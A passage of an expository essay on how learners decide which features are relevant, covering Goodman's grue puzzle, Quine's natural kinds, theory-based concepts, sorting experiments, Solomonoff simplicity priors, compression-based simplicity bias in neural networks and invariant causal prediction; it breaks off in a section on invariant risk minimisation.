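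People can see whether a thing is green without consulting a calendar, and this is a reasonable objection. The difference between "green" and "grue" is real, but it comes from human eyesight. Nothing about the emeralds themselves gives us reason to think that the properties human eyes detect are the ones that will carry over to new cases. If anything, the objection supports the claim that the learner brings the distinction to the task.

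Goodman called a predicate *projectible* if past cases support applying it to new ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), the paradox shows that nobody can learn by induction without separating projectible predicates from the rest. Goodman separated them by *entrenchment*. People project a hypothesis when they adopt it after checking some but not all of its cases, and a predicate becomes more entrenched each time they project a hypothesis that uses it. If two hypotheses fit the evidence but disagree about new cases, Goodman's rule is to drop the one whose predicate is much less entrenched. People have made predictions using "green" for thousands of years and almost none using "grue", so the rule drops the hypothesis about grue. Entrenchment belongs to the class of things a predicate picks out, not to the word itself, so a newly coined synonym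 for "green" is as entrenched as "green".

Entrenchment is a form of prior specification because a record of past use comes from outside the labelled examples. It also fits Goodman's idea that the relevant features are the ones people have found a use for. But Dorst (2014) observes in *Entrenchment and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* that philosophers have paid surprisingly little attention to entrenchment as a solution, compared with the puzzle itself.

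One difficulty is that a people who had always made predictions about grue and bleen would, by the same rule, be right to expect blue emeralds in 2051. Goodman could tolerate this, because he thought that good rules of induction are the ones that fit the inferences people are willing to accept. But the two peoples make conflicting predictions about an emerald dug up in 2051, so at least one of them will be wrong. Entrenchment seems to describe well which features people treat as relevant, but it gives them little reason to think they have chosen the right ones. It also can't explain how anyone made the first prediction, when no predicate had a record of past predictions.

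### Goodman and Quine on similarity

Another way to defend "green" is to appeal to similarity instead of vocabulary, and say that green emeralds resemble one another and grue ones don't. Goodman attacked this defense in *Seven Strictures on Similarity*, where he called similarity "a pretender, an impostor, a quack" and supported the criticism with everyday cases.

Letters of the alphabet are a good example, because children learn them from labelled examples. A handwritten "a" looks more like a "d" than like a capital "A", yet we class it with the capital. When Goodman looked for a respect in which all "a"s are alike, the best he could find was that they are all "a"s, so calling them alike adds nothing. Similarly, two runs of an experiment always differ in some ways, and scientists need at least part of a theory before they can say whether the second run repeated the first.

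Purposes matter as well as theories. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may sort the luggage by shape or colour, the pilot cares about weight, and the passengers care about who owns each bag and where it is going. Goodman also imagined three glasses, two with colourless liquid and one with bright red liquid. The two colourless ones look most alike, but one holds water and the other holds hydrochloric acid, while the red liquid is water with a drop of vegetable dye. Goodman grouped the plain water with the red because he was thirsty.

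The glasses are weaker evidence for the relativity of similarity than they seem. Once someone has settled on a purpose, which glasses belong together is a matter of fact, as with the blue eggs in the factory. A thirsty person who grouped the glasses by colour would be making a dangerous mistake and could drink the acid. Purposes therefore play a different role from theories. Evidence can show that a theory is false, but a purpose is neither true nor false, so the presence of acid would not show that someone who wanted to arrange the glasses by colour had the wrong purpose.

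In *Natural Kinds*, the philosopher W. V. Quine (1969) accepted that the general notion of similarity is scientifically dubious, but he did not think people could do without it. He answered Goodman's puzzle by arguing that two green emeralds are more similar than two grue ones would be if only one of the grue ones were green. On his account, green things form a kind, and a predicate is projectible if it picks out a kind.

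This would be circular if "kind" just meant "what people are willing to project", so Quine also explained where the sense of similarity comes from. Some of it is innate. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. Without some innate spacing of stimuli by similarity, Quine wrote, "all stimuli would be equally alike and equally different", and no creature could acquire a habit. This is Watanabe's result applied to animals, since a creature that weighted all features equally could not learn.

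Quine thought that natural selection had produced this innate standard, to the extent that it fits the regularities in nature. In his account, a person's sense of similarity then changes and multiplies with age, and science eventually replaces the animal sense with standards that depend on theory. Biologists, for instance, first grouped vertebrates by their backbones, but came to think that descent from a common ancestor mattered instead.

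The appeal to evolution does not solve Goodman's puzzle. Every human ancestor lived before 2050, so a creature that expected grue things would have eaten the same fruit and avoided the same snakes as one that expected green things, and selection could not have favored either. Ebtekar and colleagues' argument that selection cannot create a bias supports the same conclusion. Quine was using current science to explain why human guesses about kinds are as good as they are, and did not claim to have justified induction from nothing. His explanation seems plausible for anyone who already trusts the science.

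In *Notes on Quine's Natural Kinds* (1987), the computer scientist John McCarthy thought that researchers had to solve some philosophical problems and evade others to build intelligent machines, and that this was probably one to evade. Programmers could do so by choosing the predicates themselves. None of the 243 rules in Mitchell's learner involves anything like "grue", because a person had already written down the five features.

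Quine's account supports the view that theories decide relevance, but also limits it. Theory is the mature standard of relevance in his account, but a learner has to start with some weights before it has any theory. Infants seem to follow this order. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) cites a study by Kolstad and Baillargeon of how infants aged 10 to 12 months generalise from cups to other containers. Infants with no specific knowledge relied on overall resemblance. After experience of how a bottom helps to keep things in, they relied on that property instead.

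### Theories as selectors of features

Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin brought these arguments into the psychology of concepts with *The Role of Theories in Conceptual Coherence* (1985). Psychologists at the time commonly explained categories by similarity. On this account, people classify a new animal as a dog because it shares more features with dogs than with anything else. Murphy and Medin asked which features count. A plum and a lawnmower both weigh less than 10,000 kg, less than 10,001 kg, and so on without end. Neither existed ten million years ago, neither can hear well, and both can be dropped. They also differ in infinitely many ways.

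Weighting the features helps only if something constrains the weights. If "striped" had enough weight, a zebra would be more like a barber's pole than like a horse. Nobody thinks it is, but saying that stripes have a low weight only redescribes that fact. Murphy and Medin proposed that people's background theories determine which features count and how much weight each one gets. They used "theory" to mean any body of explanatory beliefs, which need not be scientific or even correct. For example, people know that stripes on a pole are paint and that a zebra's body works much as a horse's does.

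On this account, similarity is at least as much a result of having a concept as a reason for it. A theory can also make a feature relevant that nobody had listed in advance. If a guest at a party jumps into the swimming pool fully dressed, the other guests may conclude that he is drunk. Jumping into pools is hardly part of what "drunk" means, and few people would name it as a typical feature of drunks. The guests classify him as drunk because that would explain his behaviour.

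Medin, Goldstone and Gentner collect several findings that fit this view. Lawrence Barsalou found that people judged a raccoon and a snake to be much more alike when the context was pets than when there was no context. Chi, Feltovich and Glaser found that novices grouped physics problems by surface features, while experts grouped them by the principle needed for the solution. The experts could presumably see the surface features as well as the novices could. The two groups differed in what they knew, and the experts' grouping is more useful for solving the problems.

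### Experiments on background knowledge

In *Family Resemblance, Conceptual Cohesiveness, and Category Construction*, Medin, Wattenmaker and Hampson (1987) studied how people divide things into groups of their own choosing. They drew ten cartoon animals, each with one of two kinds of head, four or eight legs, spots or stripes, and a long or short tail. Two were opposites on all four traits, and each of the other eight differed from one of those two in a single trait. Students had to sort the animals into two equal groups in whatever way seemed natural.

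The best division, judged by the number of matching traits, puts each of the two opposites with its four near-copies. No student chose this division, and all of them sorted by a single trait, such as the number of legs, and ignored the rest.

The experimenters then tried supplying a theory. They told 50 people that the animals belonged to two genetically related groups, and asked them to think about how each trait might be a good adaptation. Of the 50, 49 still sorted by a single trait, and the other went by which animals looked "rough and tough". Some of them were also given a specific story, in which half the animals lived on top of the water and half at the bottom, with the two opposite animals labelled as the best adapted top dweller and bottom dweller. Most of the written explanations in this group mentioned the survival value of traits, often including traits that had played no part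 in the sorting. People seem to have used the theory to justify a choice they had made on other grounds.

Knowledge made a clear difference when it linked particular features to each other. In another experiment, 38 people sorted eight cards, each listing five symptoms. Two pairs of features always varied together. On some people's cards, for instance, every patient had either dizziness and earache or weight gain and high blood pressure. Every patient also had either a sore throat and a skin rash or itchiness and a raised white cell count. Both contrasts fit the cards equally well, and each divides them into two equal groups. But it is easier to think of a reason why dizziness and earache go together (an ear infection can cause both) than why a sore throat and a rash do.

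Twenty-one people sorted by the symptoms that were easy to link and seven by the ones that were not. Each symptom appeared in an easy pair for half the people and in a hard pair for the other half, so the result can't be due to some symptoms being more striking than others. The experimenters repeated the test with 24 people, using descriptions of animals in which "brightly coloured" and "poisonous" were easy to link and "slow" and "long tail" were not. Sixteen people sorted by the features that were easy to link and five by the ones that were not.

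This resembles the case of the red cubes and blue balls, since the cards did not favour either division and people used their beliefs to choose between them. But background knowledge did not fully determine how people sorted. Of the 49 people who sorted by one of the pairs, 12 chose the pair that was hard to link. The experimenters had also used informal guesswork to decide which pairs were easy to link.

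A further experiment replaced the ten animals with ten women, each described by a name and four personality traits, and kept the same pattern of matches. In an earlier version with unconnected traits, such as "careless" and "gullible", only one of 16 people had sorted by overall resemblance. A quarter did so when all the traits related to being outgoing or withdrawn, and over 70% did when each woman's traits were also worded differently instead of repeating the same few words on every card. Most of them explained their groups with phrases like "fun to be with" and did not mention extroverts and introverts.

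Telling people that some of the women were spies and the others were waitresses at a truck stop had much less effect. With the unconnected traits, 4 of 19 people sorted by overall resemblance when the same words recurred across the women, and none of nine did when different words were used for each woman. A theme apparently has to explain why the features go together, not just name the two groups.

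People in these experiments sorted items without labels, apart from the two opposite animals in the story about the water. The experiments show which groupings people find natural, and this is some evidence of the rule they would try first if somebody labelled the cards. The experiments do not show how many contrary examples people would need before giving up a rule that made sense to them.

### Can comparison itself fix the respects?

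Eight years after his paper with Murphy, Medin defended similarity in a paper with Goldstone and Gentner. They agreed with Goodman that "A is similar to B" means little until one knows in what respects, but argued that comparing two things usually settles the respects, and does so in a regular way.

Part of their evidence comes from the psychologist Amos Tversky, who asked people which of three countries was most similar to Austria. When the choices were Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden and 36% chose Hungary. When Norway replaced Poland, only 14% chose Sweden and 60% chose Hungary. Judgements of similarity do shift, as Goodman had said, but this shift was predictable from how another group of people had sorted the same countries into pairs. With Poland in the set, they put Austria with Sweden, presumably because Poland and Hungary were communist. With Norway in the set, they put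 Sweden with Norway and Austria with Hungary, by location. When people compare the members of a set, they give more weight to features that divide it neatly.

Medin, Goldstone and Gentner also ran an experiment with ambiguous drawings, such as an object with three prongs and a bump that could pass for a fourth. Twenty-four students listed the similarities and differences between this drawing and a second one, which clearly had three prongs for some students and four for others. Students mostly saw in the ambiguous drawing whatever the clear one had. Over 17 sets of drawings, an average of 15.75 descriptions of the ambiguous drawing per set agreed with the clear drawing beside it, and 4.86 agreed with the clear drawing that the student had not seen. The effect appeared even in the lists of differences, where a student might write that one of the four prongs was warped.

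Their explanation is that people *align* the two things by matching parts that play the same role, such as the sun and the nucleus when comparing the solar system to an atom. People then guess that a property of one thing also holds for the other, and they give a match more weight if it belongs to a larger system of connected matches. They ignore the sun's yellow color because it connects to nothing in the atom, but keep the fact that smaller bodies revolve around a more massive one. The researchers also pointed out that similarity is useful partly because it is vague. Someone who says that an unfamiliar snake is like a rattlesnake leaves room for shared properties that nobody has checked, including a poisonous bite.

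The alignment account is a good answer to the charge that similarity is empty, but it is less successful at explaining which features are relevant. Chiappe (1998) objected in *Similarity, relevance, and the comparison process* that relevance also varies with the goals of the person who makes the comparison, so the account may run into Goodman's difficulty again. In the blocks example, a red ball shares its colour with a red cube and its shape with a blue ball. Each comparison has a definite result, but a learner who wants to know whether the red ball will stay on the table still has to decide which result to use.

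### Kinds that causes hold together

From the late 1980s, the philosopher Richard Boyd developed a different reply. He held that many natural kinds are clusters of properties that occur together because some underlying mechanism keeps them together. The members of a species, for example, share many traits because they interbreed and have common ancestors. No trait has to be present in every member, so a three-legged zebra with no stripes is still a zebra.

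On Boyd's view, the zebra belongs with the horse because common descent explains why they share hooves, teeth and a way of digesting grass. Someone who discovers a new fact about the horse's liver therefore has good reason to expect something similar in the zebra. A zebra and a barber's pole share stripes, but nothing else follows from the stripes, because no common mechanism produced them. "Grue" fails in the same way, since no known mechanism makes a stone's colour depend on whether somebody examined it before 2050. The argument about emeralds then depends on what the world is like, and need not involve people's interests.

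Murphy and Medin's view seems to need something like Boyd's, because people's theories would be of little use for choosing features if there were no real mechanisms for the theories to be about. Boyd's view also explains how a theory can lead people to pick the wrong features, which is puzzling if theories themselves make features relevant.

But causes do not remove the need for a choice. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its entry on natural kinds, species evolve, so it is difficult to say when a new species has begun and the ancestral one has ended. Any line a biologist draws has a chain of causes on both sides. Boyd himself accepted that kinds are natural relative to the needs of a particular field of inquiry, so interests still matter, though the world limits which interests a kind can serve. Many concepts do not follow causal clusters at all. A cook teaching a child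 the concept "vegetable" would include tomatoes and exclude apples, although botanists class both as fruits.

### One answer to several problems

Murphy and Medin proposed that theories solve what they called the problem of conceptual coherence, roughly the question of what holds a concept together. A philosophical objection is that this name covers several problems, and that theories do not solve any of them in general.

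One of these problems is what makes a concept useful and informative. That depends on what the concept is used for, and there may be no general answer, as with what makes a tool useful. A second problem is what makes a concept refer to the things it does. Theories don't seem to explain this, because people who believed that whales were fish were still talking about whales, and a customer who knows no chemistry can still ask for a gold ring. A third problem is what makes a set of objects a single category. Sometimes a theory does, but "things in this drawer" is also a good category, and its only requirement is being in the drawer. A fourth problem is why concepts combine as they do. Most people expect a wooden spoon to be bigger than a metal one, but they may remember this from kitchens rather than derive it from a theory.

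The objection mainly weakens the claim that concepts are made of theories. The narrower claim, that beliefs about how features connect can determine which features people attend to, does not depend on solving all four problems, and the experiment with symptoms supports it directly. An ear infection really can cause both dizziness and earache, but the experiment would presumably have had the same result if the link had been a popular myth.

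A learner also has to get its theories from somewhere. Someone who ignores the colour of the blocks because round things roll must once have learned that round things roll. The first balls this person saw also had colours, weights and owners, and they rolled on particular days of the week. To arrive at a theory about shape, the person had to settle which of these features was relevant. If the person learned the theory from a parent, the parent or somebody before the parent had to work it out, and the first person to do so had no theory of rolling to guide them.

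## The view that a general preference for simplicity is enough

A learner who tries short rules first will try "round things roll" before a longer rule that also mentions who owns the object and what day it is. The learner will leave out the owner and the day without knowing anything about what makes things roll. The same preference could be used to learn about blocks, mushrooms and emails. If it were enough, a learner could start without a theory, and nobody would have to tell it which features matter.

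### Simplicity as the length of a program

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, compare a string of one thousand 9s with a random number a thousand digits long. Both take a thousand digits to write out. But a one-line program can print the 9s, while a program that prints the random number has to contain all of its digits. (The phrase "a random thousand-digit number" is short, but it fits a vast number of strings and so doesn't describe any particular one.)

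The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a string $x$, named after the mathematician Andrey Kolmogorov, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it:

$$K(x) = \min_p\{\text{length}(p) : U(p) = x\}.$$

Here $U$ is a fixed computer or programming language, and $U(p)$ is what it prints when it runs program $p$. The complexity of a rule is the length of the shortest program that applies it.

Very few strings have a description much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than $2^{n-k+1}$ programs of at most $n-k$ bits, and each prints at most one string, so fewer than one in $2^{k-1}$ of the $n$-bit strings can be shortened by $k$ bits. Fewer than one string in a thousand can be shortened by even 11 bits.

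In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed using program length to decide how seriously to take each hypothesis before seeing any data. In the simplest version, a hypothesis $h$ gets the weight

$$w(h) = 2^{-K(h)}.$$

Each extra bit needed to state a rule halves its starting weight, so a rule that takes ten more bits starts with about a thousandth of the weight. Every rule that a computer could apply gets a weight above zero. The weights are like the probabilities of writing each program by tossing a coin for each bit, where a particular 20-bit program has probability $2^{-20}$. The learner raises the weight of rules that predict the data well, lowers the weight of the others, and predicts by a weighted vote.

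Concept learning fits this scheme because one can write the labelled examples in a row, add an unlabelled one and predict its label. Rathmanner and Hutter bound the total difference between the learner's predictions and the best possible ones over an infinite sequence. The bound is $K(\mu)\ln 2$, where $\mu$ is the true source of the data, so the learner picks up simple patterns quickly and complicated ones slowly.

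A preference for simplicity helps the learner somewhat with relevance, because mentioning a feature takes bits. Naming one feature out of 200 takes nearly eight bits, so each unnecessary feature in a rule divides the rule's weight by about 200. A person's theories can also enter the calculation. Rathmanner and Hutter suggest measuring the complexity of a rule $h$ relative to background knowledge $y$, written $K(h \mid y)$, the length of the shortest program for $h$ when the computer already has $y$. For a learner that knows some mechanics, a rule about shape may take hardly any extra bits. On this view, theories are useful because they shorten the descriptions of some rules, but a learner can begin without them.

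No computer can calculate $K$ exactly in general, so none can run Solomonoff's method as defined. Testing the idea requires a substitute, such as the size of a compressed file, which gives an upper limit on $K$.

### Why one bias might serve for every task

The no-free-lunch theorems, which average uniformly over all labellings, seem to rule out a bias that works everywhere. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) reply in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that almost all of those labellings are incompressible. They prove a version of the theorem showing that if the labels are random, then with high probability no classifier whose description is short compared with the number of examples can do appreciably better than guessing, even on those examples.

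We can measure whether real labels are different. Suppose two people have the same 50,000 photographs, and one has to send the other the labels, each drawn from ten classes. A plain list takes about 166,000 bits. The sender could instead use a compressed neural network that predicts the labels, plus the information needed to correct its mistakes. If this message is shorter than the list, the labels have a pattern. Goldblum and colleagues calculated this for photographs and for a range of data tables, and in most cases the message was much shorter. Random labels could almost never be compressed this much.

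They also trained networks designed for images on tables of data, such as records of advertising clicks and airline delays, treating each entry in a row as a pixel. These networks combine neighbouring pixels, which is useful for photographs, but neighbouring entries in the tables had no special connection. The networks still performed well, and a limit on their error calculated from their compressed size was close to their actual error on new cases.

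To test language models, the researchers generated number sequences from short formulas, such as $(2+i)\times i$, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15, .... GPT-3, a language model from 2020, assigned a sequence roughly exponentially lower probability as the shortest formula for it got longer, and the drop was steeper in the largest version of the model. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights produced repetitive sequences far more often than coin tosses would. In 2025 Chris Mingard and colleagues reported a similar result for simple networks that compute yes-or-no functions. When they set the weights at random, functions with short descriptions came up exponentially more often than functions with long ones.

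Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, builds a more general case on these results, which include his own work with Goldblum. He distinguishes *restriction* biases, which exclude hypotheses, from *soft* biases, which favour some over others. The "and" language in Mitchell's chapter is a restriction bias, so a learner confined to it can never acquire the concept "large and wooden, unless it is red and dull". A learner with a soft bias would try "large and wooden" first, then add the exception after seeing enough red, dull blocks whose labels contradicted that rule.

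Wilson's example is a fifteenth-degree polynomial fitted with a penalty that grows with the power of $x$. If the data lie on a line, the method returns a line, and it uses higher powers only when they are needed to fit the data. In his tests, this did at least as well as both a second-degree polynomial and an unpenalised fifteenth-degree polynomial, whatever the amount of data.

A standard guarantee supports this approach. For a rule $h$ and $n$ independent examples, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

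$$\text{error on new cases} \;\le\; \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{K(h)\ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

This formula depends on the length of the rule the learner ends up with, rather than the number of rules in the class, which made the corresponding formula for empirical risk minimisation useless for a learner that could express every rule. If a network compresses to 10,000 bits after training on a million examples, then with 95% probability its error on new cases is at most about six percentage points above its training error. For a real network with millions of adjustable weights, trained to sort small photographs into ten classes, Wilson cites a guarantee of at most 16.6% error.

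Wilson reports that larger networks, although they can express more rules, often learn simpler ones, and can take up less storage after training and compression. The reason is still an open question. He tentatively suggests that, as a network grows, the weight settings that give simple, accurate rules come to outnumber those that fit the training data but do badly on other cases. If so, the training method matters less than people have often assumed. In one experiment he cites, researchers drew weights at random until they found some that fitted the training data, and the resulting networks did about as well on new cases as networks trained in the usual way.

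All this is good evidence that a shared bias accounts for much of the success of ordinary prediction, but weaker evidence about which feature is relevant. The guarantee for short rules, like the one for empirical risk minimisation, covers only new cases from the same source as the training examples, so it holds for both "red" and "a cube".

Someone also has to choose how strong the bias should be, and the best strength seems to differ between tasks. Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, varied the strength in CLIP, a family of models that match images with text. They counted a model as having a stronger bias if it responded more to the coarse structure of an image than to fine detail. The best bias for classifying small photographs of everyday objects was stronger than the best one for wildlife pictures from camera traps. Strengthening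 the bias in one model raised its accuracy on ordinary photographs from 96.0% to 96.7%, but its accuracy on photographs with tiny changes designed to fool it fell from 41% to 27%.

### Trading the length of a rule against its mistakes

With few examples, a short rule that makes some mistakes can be better than a long rule that makes none. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) uses this trade-off to predict which feature a network will rely on.

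Their theory uses a *two-part code*, much like the message about the photographs. The sender first describes a rule and then spends some bits on each label to make up for what the rule fails to predict. If the rule gives the correct label a probability of $p$, that label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is one bit if the rule is no better than a coin toss, and about 0.15 bits if $p$ is 0.9. When labels are noisy, some of this cost is unavoidable, and it is the same for every rule. What matters for comparing rules is therefore

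$$\text{cost}(h) = L(h) + N \cdot d(h),$$

where $L(h)$ is the length of the rule in bits, $N$ is the number of examples, and $d(h)$ is the average number of *excess* bits per label, beyond what the best possible predictor would need. (In statistics $d(h)$ is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true label probabilities and the rule's.) The theory predicts that the learner will use whichever rule has the lowest cost.

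Suppose an incidental rule takes 100 bits to state and wastes 0.2 bits per label, an essential rule takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.05 bits per label, and a rule that uses every available cue takes 5,000 bits and wastes none. The third rule can predict labels better than the essential rule if, for example, labellers make mistakes and something in the background of the picture shows who was labelling.

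| Rule | Cost for 1,000 examples | Cost for 20,000 examples | Cost for 200,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidental: $100 + 0.2N$ | **300** | 4,100 | 40,100 |
| Essential: $1{,}000 + 0.05N$ | 1,050 | **2,000** | 11,000 |
| Every cue: $5{,}000 + 0N$ | 5,000 | 5,000 | **5,000** |

Two rules give equally long total descriptions when the number of examples equals the difference in the rules' lengths divided by the difference in their excess bits per example. The essential rule gives a shorter total than the incidental one after $900 / 0.15 = 6{,}000$ examples, and the rule that uses every cue gives a shorter total than the essential one after $4{,}000 / 0.05 = 80{,}000$. The essential rule therefore gives the shortest total description only between 6,000 and 80,000 examples.

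There may be no such range. If the incidental rule used only 0.06 extra bits per label, the essential rule would need 90,000 examples to overtake it, and by then the rule that uses every cue would already take fewer bits than either.

### The coloured digits and the watermark

Marty and colleagues tested the theory on images of handwritten digits. The task was to say whether the digit was at least 5. The images came from two simulated environments, and the relation between features and labels stayed fixed within each. In one environment the digits labelled "at least 5" were red and the rest were green, and in the other the colours were reversed.

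In one test, three quarters of the images came from the same environment, so a network that went by colour could be right 75% of the time. A network that went by shape could be right every time, but shape is harder to learn. The theory predicted that networks would rely on colour when they had few examples and on shape when they had more.

In another test the two environments were equally common, which made colour useless by itself. The researchers also flipped 15% of the labels at random, limiting shape to at most 85% accuracy. They then added a "watermark", a pattern of dark and light pixels down the right-hand edge of each image, with a different set of 50 patterns for each environment. A network that memorised all 100 patterns could identify the environment an image came from and then read the label off the colour, even if the researchers had flipped that label. The theory predicted that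 networks would rely on shape at intermediate numbers of examples and on the watermark at large ones.

To make these predictions, the researchers had to measure the length of each rule. They trained networks on data in which they had shuffled every feature except one, and added up the excess bits needed to encode new examples using the networks' predictions before learning levelled off. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples. To find out which features a network relied on in the actual tests, they shuffled one feature at a time across the test images and recorded how far accuracy fell.

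The networks switched features at close to the predicted numbers of examples in both tests. When the watermark was present, reliance on shape rose, peaked, and then fell as the networks began to use the watermark. The researchers then varied the noise and the number of watermark patterns. Networks stopped using colour sooner when it was a less reliable guide to the label, and began using the watermark later when there were more patterns to memorise. Across all the variations, the correlation between predicted and observed switching points was 0.976. The main discrepancy was that the networks switched gradually, using a mixture of features near the switching point, whereas the theory predicts an abrupt switch.

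This is unusually precise agreement for a theory of which features a network will use. But the result is narrow, because the researchers measured the length of each rule by training the same kind of network. The experiment shows that how quickly a network learns each feature on its own predicts which one it will use when all are present, but not that the network finds the shortest program in any general sense. The networks were also small, with two hidden layers, and the features were easy to separate. Marty and colleagues expect less clear results when several features are partly predictive and interact.

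The result goes against the common advice to collect more data. More images would have helped a network that still relied on colour, but they caused a network that relied on shape to stop using it. Marty and colleagues suggest that limiting the data can protect the intended feature. That seems hard to do in practice, since one would need to know roughly where both switching points were.

### Simplicity in which language?

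The main objection to this approach is that the length of a description depends on the language. Goodman made this point about English with his "grue" example, and it applies equally to programs. Someone can design a programming language in which a single symbol prints a particular string of a million random digits, which makes that string extremely simple in that language.

The usual reply is that the choice of language makes only a limited difference. If $U$ and $V$ are two general-purpose languages, a programmer can write an interpreter in $U$ that runs any program written in $V$. Anyone with a short $V$ program for a string can then get a $U$ program by putting the interpreter in front of it. This gives

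$$K_U(x) \le K_V(x) + c,$$

where $c$ is the length of the interpreter. The constant $c$ is the same for every string. If it is 2,000 bits, it hardly matters for a string whose complexity is ten million.

Rathmanner and Hutter add that reasonable languages have short interpreters for each other. A language with a million random digits built in has no short interpreter in these languages, because any interpreter for it would have to contain the digits. They admit there is no rigorous definition of a "natural" language. Their test requires an agreed language to compare others with, and nobody has agreed on one.

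The constant matters when there are few examples. If a different language reversed the lengths of the two rules in the invented example, the essential rule would take 100 bits and the incidental rule 1,000. The essential rule would then need fewer bits in total from the first example onwards, whereas before it took 6,000 examples to catch up. With 1,000 examples, the choice of language therefore determines which feature the learner uses, but with 20,000 the learner favours the essential rule in either language.

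The constant also matters when two rules fit the examples equally well, however many examples there are. "Red" and "a cube" both label every red cube and blue ball correctly, so only their lengths distinguish them. If the language has equally short names for colours and shapes, the two rules tie. If "red" takes ten fewer bits to express than "a cube", it has about a thousand times the weight, and seeing a million of these blocks doesn't change that ratio.

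Rathmanner and Hutter say that the choice of language matters only for short sequences. This is true of predictions about more red cubes and blue balls, but the choice still matters when predicting the first red ball, even after a long sequence. Their bound on total error means that the learner would soon correct itself if red balls kept arriving. They also suggest starting the sequence with everything the learner already knows, perhaps all of science, so that it is never short. This would probably help with the red ball, but only because the added knowledge includes facts about colours and shapes.

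Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, argues that there is a more basic difficulty than the size of a constant. Any method that assigns probabilities to sequences also defines a code, in which a sequence with probability $p$ gets a description of $-\log_2 p$ bits, so more probable sequences have shorter descriptions. Every predictor therefore has *some* simplicity bias, including one that predicts that emeralds will turn out blue after 2050. Advice to prefer simple hypotheses rules out nothing until someone specifies the code, and choosing a code already requires arguing for a particular inductive bias.

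There are two problems with replying that Solomonoff's method is an ideal that real learners should approximate as closely as they can. Sterkenburg points out that any method a computer can run counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's, given a suitable choice of language and limits on computing time. Approximations also lose the property that made the ideal attractive, its ability to eventually predict every computable sequence correctly. The philosopher Hilary Putnam gave the essential argument in 1963. For any predictor that a computer can run, one can build a sequence of 0s and 1s by always choosing a next digit to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns it.

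This seems decisive against the idea that simplicity gives a learner an assumption-free bias. It is a weaker objection to the measurements by Goldblum and colleagues, which used ordinary arithmetic formulas and the sizes of compressed networks, and could have come out the other way. Real data and neural networks do seem to share a bias towards descriptions that are short in familiar languages, which is a substantial fact about both. Sterkenburg calls such findings interesting and possibly significant, but considers them only a starting point for working out which kinds of data the bias suits.

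Even if everyone agreed on a language, a rule's ranking under a preference for simplicity would depend only on its length and how well it predicts the labels. The intentions of the person who supplied the labels affect neither. In the watermark test, the rule that combined watermark and colour was the best way to predict the labels, because it also predicted the ones that the researchers had deliberately flipped. Nobody who wanted a machine to read digits would want that rule. In the invented case, a person could make the learner choose the essential rule at any number of examples by telling it to ignore the other cues. Without that instruction, a learner that prefers simplicity always selects a rule, but it selects the intended one only between 6,000 and 80,000 examples.

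## The view that stable causal relations mark the relevant features

In the watermark test, the networks received the images from both environments mixed together. If the images had been separated by environment, a simple comparison of the two sets would have shown that the relation between colour and label reverses between them, while the relation between shape and label stays the same.

On the causal view, a learner finds out which features are relevant by checking which relations survive a change of circumstances. A ball rolls because of its shape, so it will also roll in another room or in another coat of paint. Red blocks tended to stay put only because somebody had painted the cubes red, and whoever paints the next box may choose differently. Relevance is then a fact about what produces the label, and a learner can discover it without a theory of rolling.

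Physicists have long reasoned this way. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) quotes Eugene Wigner on how a falling body's motion depends on its initial position and velocity but not on the lighting or the temperature of nearby objects. Lopez-Paz also draws on the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a fact is objective if it is invariant under all admissible transformations. On this view, which facts count as objective depends on which transformations are admissible.

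### Testing every set of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned the idea into a statistical procedure. It relies on the fact that, given the values of all the label's direct causes, the probabilities of the label stay the same when someone interferes with any part of the system except the label itself. This may not hold if a direct cause is left out.

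The procedure needs data from at least two environments. For every possible set of features, it tests whether the relation between those features and the label is the same in all of them, and it rejects the sets that fail. It then reports only the features that appear in every remaining set:

$$\hat{S} = \bigcap_{S \text{ not rejected}} S.$$

The true set of direct causes should pass the test, so any feature that appears in every set that passes must be a direct cause. If the test wrongly rejects the true set at most 5% of the time, the procedure reports only direct causes with probability at least 95%.

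Suppose there are two boxes of blocks. In one, half the blocks are cubes, 90% of the cubes are red and 90% of the balls are blue. In the other, three quarters of the blocks are cubes, 60% of the cubes are red and 60% of the balls are blue. As before, cubes stay put and balls roll off.

| Features in the set | Is the relation the same in both boxes? |
|---|---|
| none | No: 50% of blocks stay put in one box and 75% in the other |
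| colour | No: 90% of red blocks stay put in one box and 82% in the other |
| shape | Yes |
| shape and colour | Yes, because colour adds nothing once the shape is known |

Shape is the only feature in both of the remaining sets, so the procedure reports shape. It would report nothing if both boxes had the same share of cubes, because the empty set would then also pass. It also reports nothing if there is only one box, because no relation can then differ between environments. Adding environments can lengthen the list of identifiable causes but never shorten it.

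Peters and colleagues applied the method to experiments in which biologists disabled genes one at a time. One gene's activity varied more in these experiments than in untreated cells, but its relation to a second gene's activity did not change significantly. The second gene was therefore a plausible cause of the first gene's activity.

The method is less practical for photographs because each extra feature doubles the number of sets to test, so 200 features give about $10^{60}$ sets. Individual pixels are also unlikely to be causes.

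### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, wanted a method that would work on raw images. In their example, a network is trained to distinguish cows from camels. Most of the cows stand in green pastures and most of the camels in deserts, so the network learns to classify the landscape and fails on a cow at the beach. But the link between cows and grass varies between sources of data. Cows might appear on grass in 80% of the cow photographs from one country and 90% of those from another. Researchers usually shuffle their data before training, which destroys the information about this variation. The standard set of handwritten digits, for instance, is a careful shuffle of digits by different writers.

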